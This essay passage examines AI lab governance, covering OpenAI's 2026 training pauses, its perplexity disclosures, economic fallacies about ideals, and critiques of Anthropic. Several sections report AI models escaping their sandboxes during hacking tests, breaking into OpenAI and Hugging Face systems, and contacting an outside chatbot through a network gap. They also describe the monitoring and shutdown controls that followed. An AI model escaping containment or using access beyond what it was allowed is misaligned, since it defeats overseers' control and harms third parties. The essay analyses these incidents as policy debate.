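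The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Its safety committee can halt a release. An ordinary start-up lacks these safeguards, but the board's formal powers have failed before. The non-profit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. If the committee stopped a launch against management's wishes and the decision held, that would be much better evidence that the structure works than its formal powers are.

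OpenAI's most unusual commitment, made in its 2018 charter, is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In theory, rival teams could greatly reduce the risk of disaster by credibly promising to help each other instead of fighting to the end. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know neither their own skill nor their rival's run a 50% risk of disaster when enmity and the importance of skill are both 1. If such a promise halved both teams' enmity, both would choose complete safety.

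OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned project that came close to building AGI before it did, but OpenAI decides for itself which projects are value-aligned and how close they are. Sutskever and Brockman had feared a dictatorship under Hassabis only a few months before the promise, so it may never have covered DeepMind, then the lab most likely to build AGI first. The promise also doesn't apply when two labs are equally close. OpenAI has never publicly invoked it. It probably came nearest to doing so in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman talked to Amodei about a merger. An ordinary start-up would probably not have published such a promise, but there is no sign that it has slowed OpenAI down.

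Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from the original non-profit. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A claimant can lose because he sued too late or had no enforceable agreement, even if the defendant did drift from its purpose. The verdict therefore does not show that OpenAI kept to its mission, let alone that it made AI safer.

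### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as "Critical", the top risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked.

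OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab delaying a model specifically over hacking. The model, Astra, turned out to be OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

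OpenAI paused a second time after a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

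The August rules had told staff to pause any activity that set off a top-priority alarm if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alarm was top-priority, they missed the target by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This fixes the slow shutdown mechanism, but people still have to decide to give the order.

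OpenAI also began to require more evidence before training continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases would struggle to be as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes one way to gather the evidence. The company had its strongest models attack their own containment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

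OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff adopted a model widely, and the new process includes this assessment. The institute also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal safety advisory group.

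### Publishing the losses

On 22 November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which it measures before training the models to be useful assistants. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss, or log-perplexity, is

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ log p(each token, given those before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

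The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI better.

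In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing its perplexity scores despite a real disadvantage to itself. He called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity is a poor measure.

The proposal may also suit OpenAI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 700 units of error, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Developers could correct for this by measuring error per word or per character. Zarkesh, who admires the disclosure, also concedes that OpenAI may expect such a limit to favour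 it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a limit would do some good but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game it.

### OpenAI as the careless firm in other labs' arguments

Anthropic's defenders need a profit-driven firm to compare it with, and they often have OpenAI in mind. That comparison was easier to make when the best-known facts about OpenAI were the rushed launch of ChatGPT and the departure of safety staff. OpenAI has since stopped training twice in a year and published its own losses, which makes it harder to present as the more harmful alternative. In the earlier invented example, reducing the replacement firm's harm from 24 to 21 cut Anthropic's effect from +4 to +1.

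The pauses are the weaker evidence that OpenAI's motives differ from those of a profit-driven firm. Each followed an embarrassing failure, and any company whose models had broken into another firm's systems would have worried about lawsuits and customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If that is true, OpenAI paused because it had been less careful. Publishing the losses is better evidence, because no incident forced OpenAI to do it and competitors gained from it immediately.

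Anthropic's defenders could claim some credit for OpenAI's improvement. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared in September, too late to have caused the August pause. But Pachocki linked to the essay when he wrote about the need for shared safety measures, so it may well have encouraged the disclosure. To the extent that it did, OpenAI's recent behaviour is a poor guide to what the company would do without Anthropic.

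Defenders of Anthropic who still want to compare it with a careless firm could choose xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They would then have to explain why xAI, rather than OpenAI or Google, would have taken most of Anthropic's place.

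## The ideal safety lab as a standard

A critic can condemn Anthropic by comparing it with a lab that has never existed, just as a defender can make it look good by comparing it with xAI. The critic may still have a point, since a company can deserve blame for missing a standard that no other company has met. But the criticism holds only if someone could meet the standard and meeting it would do some good.

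### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

A well-known warning against careless use of ideals comes from a dispute about research funding. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky and competitors can copy the results. He concluded that governments or nonprofits should pay for it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal one. Demsetz argued that to show governments would do better, Arrow needed to compare a real market with a real government.

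Demsetz called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach" and his own the "comparative institution approach". Many economists call the first the nirvana fallacy, though Econlib points out that Demsetz wrote "approach". In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, he accepts an ideal as a yardstick if one measures every practical alternative against it. In the invented example of the four worlds, the lab falls 8 short of the ideal, and a critic who looks only at that shortfall may want it closed. But by the same yardstick, closing the lab gains only 2, and handing it to a profit-driven firm loses 4.

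Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, someone finds fault with an existing arrangement and assumes, without checking, that the alternative has none. A critic might say that investors distort Anthropic's judgement, so a government agency should take over its models. That could be right, but the agency would answer to politicians who might want weapons or good news before an election.

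The fallacy of the free lunch is to treat a cost as waste. Arrow had complained that inventors cannot insure themselves against failure. Demsetz answered that insurance costs money to provide and may be unavailable because it isn't worth the price. A critic who wants Anthropic to monitor everything its models do should likewise say what the company would give up. OpenAI's new monitoring may be worthwhile, but it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

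The last fallacy Demsetz describes is that "people could be different". Insured people tend to take less care, and he saw no sense in calling a market inefficient because its customers behave as people normally do. A critic makes this mistake by asking employees with valuable shares to judge their company's risks as impartially as a stranger would, since few people could. Asking for outside evaluators with real access is more useful, because that works even if the staff are biased.

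### Why low expectations are a poor excuse

A company could abuse that last point by claiming that any demand made of it goes against human nature. The philosopher David Estlund has spent much of his career arguing against this excuse, most fully in *Utopophobia* (2020). He accepts that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but argues that being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. In one of his examples, Bill dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. His selfishness explains why he does it but doesn't excuse him. Likewise, if Anthropic's leaders could give up the lead but won't, predicting that they won't doesn't excuse them.

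Predictions still matter when deciding what to do next. Estlund discusses a case by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in which Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts he will never write the review. He ought to accept and write it, but given that he won't write it, he had better decline so that someone else can. A safety-motivated lab is in a similar position if the best plan is to reach the frontier and stop when the danger becomes too great. Founders who doubted that they would stop had a reason not to start, and they couldn't excuse a later failure to stop by saying they had expected it.

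Amartya Sen doubted that we need the ideal. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argued that knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Likewise, an engineer with offers from Anthropic and OpenAI can compare the two labs without deciding what a perfect lab would look like.

Sen also warned against ranking options by how closely they resemble the ideal. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

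Sen's argument works well for choosing between existing options but helps less in finding new ones. OpenAI had to look to aviation and nuclear power for the idea of safety cases, because no rival's practice would have suggested so demanding a standard. Comparing the available options can also leave a lab on one of Parfit's lower peaks.

### The theory of second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made a more general version of Sen's point about the wine in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

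Trade policy is a simple example. Suppose a country can import a shirt from one neighbour for $12 or from a more distant country for $10, and charges a $4 tariff on both. Shops buy the distant country's shirts, at $14 instead of $16. The government then drops the tariff for the neighbour only, which looks like a step towards free trade. Shops switch to the neighbour's $12 shirts. They save $2 on each shirt, but the government loses $4 in tariff revenue, so the country as a whole is $2 worse off per shirt.

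A lab can go wrong in the same way by copying one feature of an ideal world. Suppose a careful lab and a careless rival are racing to build a dangerous system, and only the first system built matters. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the careful lab's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if built at full speed, and the rival's has a 30% chance. Slowing down to test would cut these chances to 4% and 20%.

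| Who slows down | Chance that the careful lab finishes first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% |
| Both | 60% | 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4% |
| Only the careful lab | 20% | 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.8% |

In the ideal world both labs slow down, but a lab that does its own part alone makes a catastrophe more likely.

The result depends on how far the lab falls behind. Slowing down unilaterally would be worth it if the lab would still finish first at least 46% of the time, or if there were at least a 47% chance that the rival would slow down too. Anyone who defends racing on these grounds therefore needs to estimate both probabilities.

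Racing may also change what the rival does. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a vicious cycle in which labs loosen their commitments for fear of falling behind, AI development speeds up, and the pressure to loosen grows. In the example, if the careful lab's racing made the rival more reckless and raised its system's risk from 30% to 50%, the overall risk would be 26%, and slowing down alone would have been safer.

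The theory also doesn't excuse every shortcoming. A lab that protects its code from theft or describes its models' risks honestly gives a careless rival little advantage. An ideal lab would do both, and a real lab has nearly the same reasons to do them whether or not other labs do.

### What an adequate project would need

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022) is the most detailed description of a good lab, and it came from people who doubted that any such lab existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted it in 2017. He described five levels for each dimension: token, improving, adequate, excellent and unrealistic.

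| Dimension | What an adequate project needs | A later event that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People with the final say who understand how AI could go wrong and will act on it, even by stopping | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he was back within five days |
| Research closure | Discoveries that bring human-level AI closer stay inside the project | Chinese developers distilled Claude |
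| Strong operational security | Nobody, including a major government, can quietly steal the code | OpenAI's own models broke into parts of its research systems in July 2026 |
| Commitment to the common good | The project means to use the technology for everyone's benefit | OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns in 2025 |
| Alignment mindset | Staff look for ways a design could fail and want positive reasons to think it safe | OpenAI set its strongest models to attack their own containment |
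| Requisite resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to get there with time to spare | Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in one quarter of 2026 |

In its 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger quoted in the comments on the post, MIRI also called for heavy priority on alignment work and a lead long enough to spend considerable time on safety. It wanted developers to understand what all the important computation in their system was doing, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. MIRI thought no project then met all its conditions but that projects could come to meet them in various ways, so it meant the standard to be attainable.

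For security, the top level of the scale, "unrealistic", means military-grade protection. Yudkowsky thought that trying to get it would probably backfire, because whoever could supply that much force might take control of the project and would not necessarily have everyone's interests at heart. The theory of second best applies here within a single lab, since the lab could lose trustworthy command by seeking perfect security.

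Adequacy can also conflict with other people's ideals. A lab that took research closure seriously would publish little about how its models work, which would make it harder for outsiders to check who was in charge and how careful they were. The resource requirement helps Anthropic's case, because meeting it takes a great deal of money and computing power. But those resources are meant to give a lab time for safety work, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month's lead.

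Another standard comes from engineers who build things that must not fail. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* draws on its author's years at a firm where colleagues made guidance systems for nuclear missiles. It responds to the complaint that people worried about extinction have neglected this kind of engineering. The essay argues that they would be wrong to start writing detailed specifications for AGI now, and that any valid part of the complaint is a criticism of OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI.

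### Three standards that critics mix up

People who say a lab "falls short" may be using any of three standards. The unattainable ideal is conduct that no real lab could manage, such as proving that a model will never do harm. The feasible ideal is the safest conduct open to a real lab, given constraints it did not create. The third standard, the lab's professed beliefs, is of a different kind because it requires only that the lab act as someone who believed its warnings would.

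It is fair to blame a lab for falling short of the feasible ideal but not the unattainable one, which can still show how the lab should improve. People will disagree, though, about which options were really open to the lab and which constraints it brought on itself. If a company signs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing contracts and then says it can't afford to slow down, it is partly responsible for that constraint.

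A lab's professed beliefs are an easier standard to apply, because the critic and the lab needn't agree about how dangerous AI is. But a lab can pass by professing less. If xAI never promised to be careful, carelessness doesn't make it hypocritical, and it does better by this standard than a lab that promised a great deal and did most of it. Hypocrisy is therefore a poor basis for ranking labs, though it is more useful for judging whether to trust a lab's next promise.

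Anthropic has set itself a fairly demanding standard. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company still takes full responsibility for its actions. Anthropic can therefore cite the AI race to explain a decision, but not to excuse it completely.

### The criticisms of November 2026

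In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, judged Anthropic mainly by its professed beliefs. He observed that the leaders of AI companies accept a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but carry on because they think they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether that could be morally right, but had no doubt that anyone who does it takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

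Soares's evidence includes a September television interview where Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately contradicted this. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone trying to change the circumstances would presumably want to tell the public plainly about the danger. However, one bad interview proves little about a company's whole conduct, and Amodei's September essay calling for the industry to slow down is evidence in Anthropic's favor.

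Zarkesh does not doubt that Amodei cares about the world. He thinks the trouble starts from Anthropic's sincere belief that it is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. Soares thinks the company should act on its beliefs more consistently. If Zarkesh is right, doing so might make things worse, and Anthropic should first question whether it is as much better than its competitors as it thinks.

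*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety presented itself as one of the signatories, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center had organised the statement. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

The signatories judge Anthropic by more than one standard in their three-sentence statement. They first charge that Anthropic is racing to build the very technology it warns about, which holds the company to its professed beliefs. The center's announcement added that the company had pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The signatories also charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, which holds it to its earlier promises. They conclude in absolute terms that Anthropic "is not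 a safe AI company", but don't say what a safe AI company would be.

The signatories would probably disagree if they tried to describe an ideal lab. Soares signed, and so did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company built on sharing AI models openly, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Any lab that met MIRI's requirement for research closure would disappoint Wolf. As Sen would have expected, people can agree that something is wrong without sharing an ideal. But Anthropic can't use such an agreement to work out what to do instead. Max Tegmark also signed, four months after reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, gave Anthropic the best grade of nine companies. He can consistently believe that Anthropic is the safest of the nine and that it isn't safe.

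Anthropic had already answered some of these charges. After Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. That is a good answer to critics who think another lab is safer, but not to those who think the whole industry is unsafe.

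The company's reply on lobbying was more specific. In October, a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic ultimately wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but thought this one would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

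### When an ideal is a fair standard

Mowshowitz's objection is a good model because he compared the bill with something Anthropic could actually have chosen. A critic who blames a lab for missing an ideal should be able to do three things:

- name what the lab should have done instead;
- show that the lab could have done it;
- count how rivals, and anyone else whose conduct matters, would have responded.

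His complaint easily meets the first two conditions, since Anthropic could have kept the draft to itself. The third is harder to meet, because Anthropic's draft might have helped if Congress would otherwise have passed a weaker bill that overrode just as much state law.

Soares's demand for plain speech about extinction is a fairly good standard, because Amodei could obviously meet it without giving any competitor a technical advantage. "Everything in your power" is too vague to test. The statement names no alternative, so it is more useful as a warning to investors than as advice to Anthropic. If its signatories want the company to stop work on self-improving AI unilaterally, they still have to estimate what OpenAI and Google would do next.

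Some critics will reject the third condition. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that what rival labs do is irrelevant. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she holds that anyone who tries to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent is doing evil. On this view, a lab has a duty not to impose a grave risk on other people, even if a worse lab exists.

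In the invented race, the chance of catastrophe is 18% when both labs run at full speed, and the careful lab's own system accounts for 6 percentage points of that. If the careful lab closes and the rival carries on alone, the chance rises to 30%, with none of it coming from the careful lab. Someone who cares only about outcomes will want the careful lab to stay open. Elmore can reply that the lab is responsible for its own 6 points, and that nobody gave it permission to impose that risk.

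A surgeon can't presume the consent of a patient who is awake, however good the odds, because the patient can be asked. The same objection applies if the lab's defenders say that people would surely agree to face an 18% risk instead of a 30% one. Asking everyone on Earth is much harder, but governments can legislate and voters can be told the truth. A lab that lobbies against strict rules can hardly claim that it had no way to find out what the public would accept.

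Most philosophers who believe in such duties also think that a large enough benefit can override them. Cutting the risk of a worldwide catastrophe by 12 percentage points may well be large enough. But 12 points is an invented number, and a lab has reason to exaggerate its estimate of how much worse its rivals would be. The duty therefore puts the burden of proof on the lab. If nobody can say with any confidence whether the lab raises or lowers the total risk, the lab should not impose its share of that risk.

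Other duties hold however rivals behave, and require much less sacrifice. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case the American judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that some precautions are so necessary that neglecting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. A radio was cheap, and fitting one didn't give more reckless tugs the lead. Similarly, giving Cooper a straight answer might have lost Anthropic some investors, but it wouldn't have put a more reckless lab ahead.

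## Telling free choices from market constraints

A lab loses very little by giving a straight answer in a television interview, but far more by slowing down or turning away customers. When critics ask for these more expensive steps, labs often reply that competition leaves them no choice. They are sometimes right, but "no choice" usually means only that the alternative was expensive, and outsiders can often estimate how expensive.

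### What refusing would have cost

A constraint makes an option unavailable to a lab or very costly. The best measure of its strength is what the lab would have lost by refusing to go along with it, in money or in months of lead over its rivals. The pressure on a frontier lab comes from five main sources:

- laws and state orders, which a lab can defy only by risking penalties;
- investors and computing contracts, which can commit it to payments years ahead;
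- customers, who can take their business to another lab;
- rivals' releases, which can make its own models look out of date;
- its own earlier choices, including the choice to compete at the frontier at all.

A shortage of money and a shortage of time excuse different choices, as Anthropic's latest delay shows. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the decision. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $2.2 billion, so even if every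 research chip had stood idle, a six-week delay would have used less than 2% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand in October.

That sum looks small given Amodei's own view of the danger. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If six weeks of extra work lowered that chance by a tenth of a percentage point (an invented figure), it would save about 8 million lives on average, for less than $300 each. Someone with Amodei's beliefs can hardly ever use cost to justify skipping a precaution that works.

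Losing months is a better excuse, because a more careless lab might take the lead and raise the risk again. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would halve a three-month lead.

### How much room executives have

Management researchers have long disagreed over whether leaders shape their companies or can change little because the environment determines which companies survive. In 1987, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein argued that leaders' influence depends on how much latitude they have, which the two called managerial discretion. Leaders tend to have more of it in a fast-growing market where products differ and the company has money to spare, and less when the company has heavy fixed investments or depends on powerful outsiders.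 On this account, an option is closed if people with power over the company would not accept it, though an imaginative leader may find acceptable options that others miss.

In a 1990 study of 100 companies in computers, chemicals and natural-gas distribution, Finkelstein and Hambrick found that long-serving top executives tended to keep the same strategy and stay close to industry norms. The pattern was clearest in computers, where executives had the most freedom to choose. So leaders' characteristics seem to affect a company's conduct most when the leaders have room to act on them.

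Outside shareholders have little power over Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who wanted the company to race harder could sell their shares but could not vote its leaders out.

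The computing contracts leave Anthropic much less freedom to choose. Kahn reports that the company has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It will owe much of this even if demand falls, whereas many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. The $475 billion equals about seven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

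Serving customers accounts for a fairly small part of what Anthropic spends on computing. It cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $9.7 billion for research and future models. Customers may want better models, but Anthropic decides how much of its computing power to use on building them.

### Testing a claimed constraint

If a rival under the same pressure acted differently, the lab probably could have too. In the reply that Constantin reported, Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. So competition did not determine how strict the safeguards had to be. This test has limits, though, because Google can use its search profits to pay for things that Anthropic may be unable to afford. Identical conduct also doesn't prove that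 labs had no choice, since they might share the same ambitions or copy one another.

Another test is whether the lab changes its conduct when the pressure eases. Anthropic delayed a training run soon after OpenAI had paused twice and Anthropic's stock-market listing had raised what Ortutay reports was $81 billion. Competitive and financial pressure had therefore probably eased, and the delay is what one would expect of a company that had wanted to slow down all along. However, a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. It then delayed the run without waiting for an agreement, so it had more freedom than he had inferred.

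Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another thought Amodei's public statement made such a trick risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Internal schedules from before the decision would settle the question if they showed a training run due to start in November.

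A lab that dislikes a constraint should want a rule that would lift it from everyone. If Anthropic automates AI research only because OpenAI does, it should support a law that limits both. In his November essay, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so his stated position passes this test. The bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker evidence because it left out these pacing ideas. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into law. That explanation is reasonable for October 2026, but it will be less convincing if later drafts also leave them out.

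### Whether Anthropic could live slightly behind the frontier

One critic has argued online that Anthropic could choose to stay a little behind the other labs and compete by making its products more pleasant to use. The critic suspected that a model 25% worse would be nearly as profitable. Others reply that only companies pursuing maximum profit can stay near the frontier, because the investors and cloud providers who fund frontier development would otherwise back someone else.

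Anthropic's third quarter is some evidence for the critic. Mowshowitz says the company's models were, for a time, worse in practice than those of OpenAI and other rivals. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, and its adjusted operating margin was 11%, so a few months of relative weakness didn't ruin the company. But customers may have stayed because they expected the next Claude to catch up, and they might be less patient with a company that planned to remain behind.

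The contracts also make a permanent lag harder to afford. If the $475 billion fell due evenly over eight years (an invented schedule), Anthropic would owe about $59 billion a year. Its revenue was running at roughly $67 billion a year in the third quarter. If weaker models cut that by a quarter, to roughly $50 billion, sales would not cover the computing bill, let alone salaries. Anthropic could use its reserves for a while, resell some of its computing power or try to renegotiate. The critic's plan was therefore much easier to follow before Anthropic signed these contracts.

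Staying behind would also weaken Anthropic's influence, but not destroy it. Amodei says in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. So Anthropic must show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed.

### Calvin's nine complaints

Nathan Calvin's October 2026 list, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, mixes decisions that competition made hard for Anthropic to avoid with others it could have avoided while losing almost nothing. This classification is a judgement based on the tests above, not Calvin's own.

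| Calvin's complaint | Main pressure on Anthropic | How free the choice looks |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Cost and supply of computing power | Follows from competing at the frontier |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Rivals and expected demand | Follows from competing at the frontier, though the size was a choice |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Rivals | Follows from competing at the frontier, though the pace was a choice |
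| Huge internal spending on speeding up AI research | Rivals | Partly free |
| Dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own | Rivals | Disputed |
| A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Legal risk | Fairly free |
| A letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for Claude's hacking | Reputation | Free |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Almost none | Free |
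| A draft federal bill that would override much state law | Opposition in Congress | Mostly free |

Anthropic's letter to Congress and its remark about second place are the easiest choices to judge. In the letter, Anthropic said that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, so it evidently could have said something else. It could also have welcomed the White House accord without mentioning second place. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. These are small matters compared with $500 billion of computing power, but they reveal more about Anthropic's judgement because it was under so little pressure to act as it did.

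The compliance framework is a less certain case. Amodei defended it, along with the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, as necessary for flexibility. A company may well prefer to make few promises in a document that regulators can enforce. But Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker alternative of this kind. If so, its rivals went without one for a time, which suggests the pressure to have one was not very strong.

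Political constraints justify the contents of Anthropic's draft bill better than its decision to circulate it. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation. This limits what can become law, but a company can ask for more than it expects to get. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic offering such weak terms as a starting point.

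Amodei answered the first four complaints differently, saying that the decisions were ordinary business and came before his September call for the industry to slow down. The timing is a defense against a charge of hypocrisy, but not against a charge that the decisions were harmful. It also makes what Anthropic did after September relevant. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The six-week delay is evidence of slowing down, though it is much too short to offset a doubling of speed.

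His more important answer was that many of Calvin's complaints followed from the race to the top. A company that wants to influence the industry from the frontier needs chips, and it will fall behind if its rivals automate research and it does not. Mowshowitz found the same reasoning in the S-1, where Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved self-improving AI.

This may be right, but then the free choice was the earlier decision to compete at the frontier. Calvin can accept that a frontier lab needs enormous computing power and still ask why Anthropic had to be one. Even as a frontier lab, Anthropic could buy $300 billion of computing power instead of $500 billion, or use less of it to automate research. Anthropic also puts the same pressure on OpenAI that OpenAI puts on it, so that pressure can't excuse everything Anthropic does without also excusing everything its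 rivals do.

### Predicaments that a lab chose

A lab that signs a huge contract and later races to pay for it has put itself under pressure. Whether this excuses the racing depends partly on a dispute in ethics. *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends actualism, the view that whether someone ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if they did it, including what they would do next. In the paper's example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. Actualists conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own laziness would stop him from completing it.

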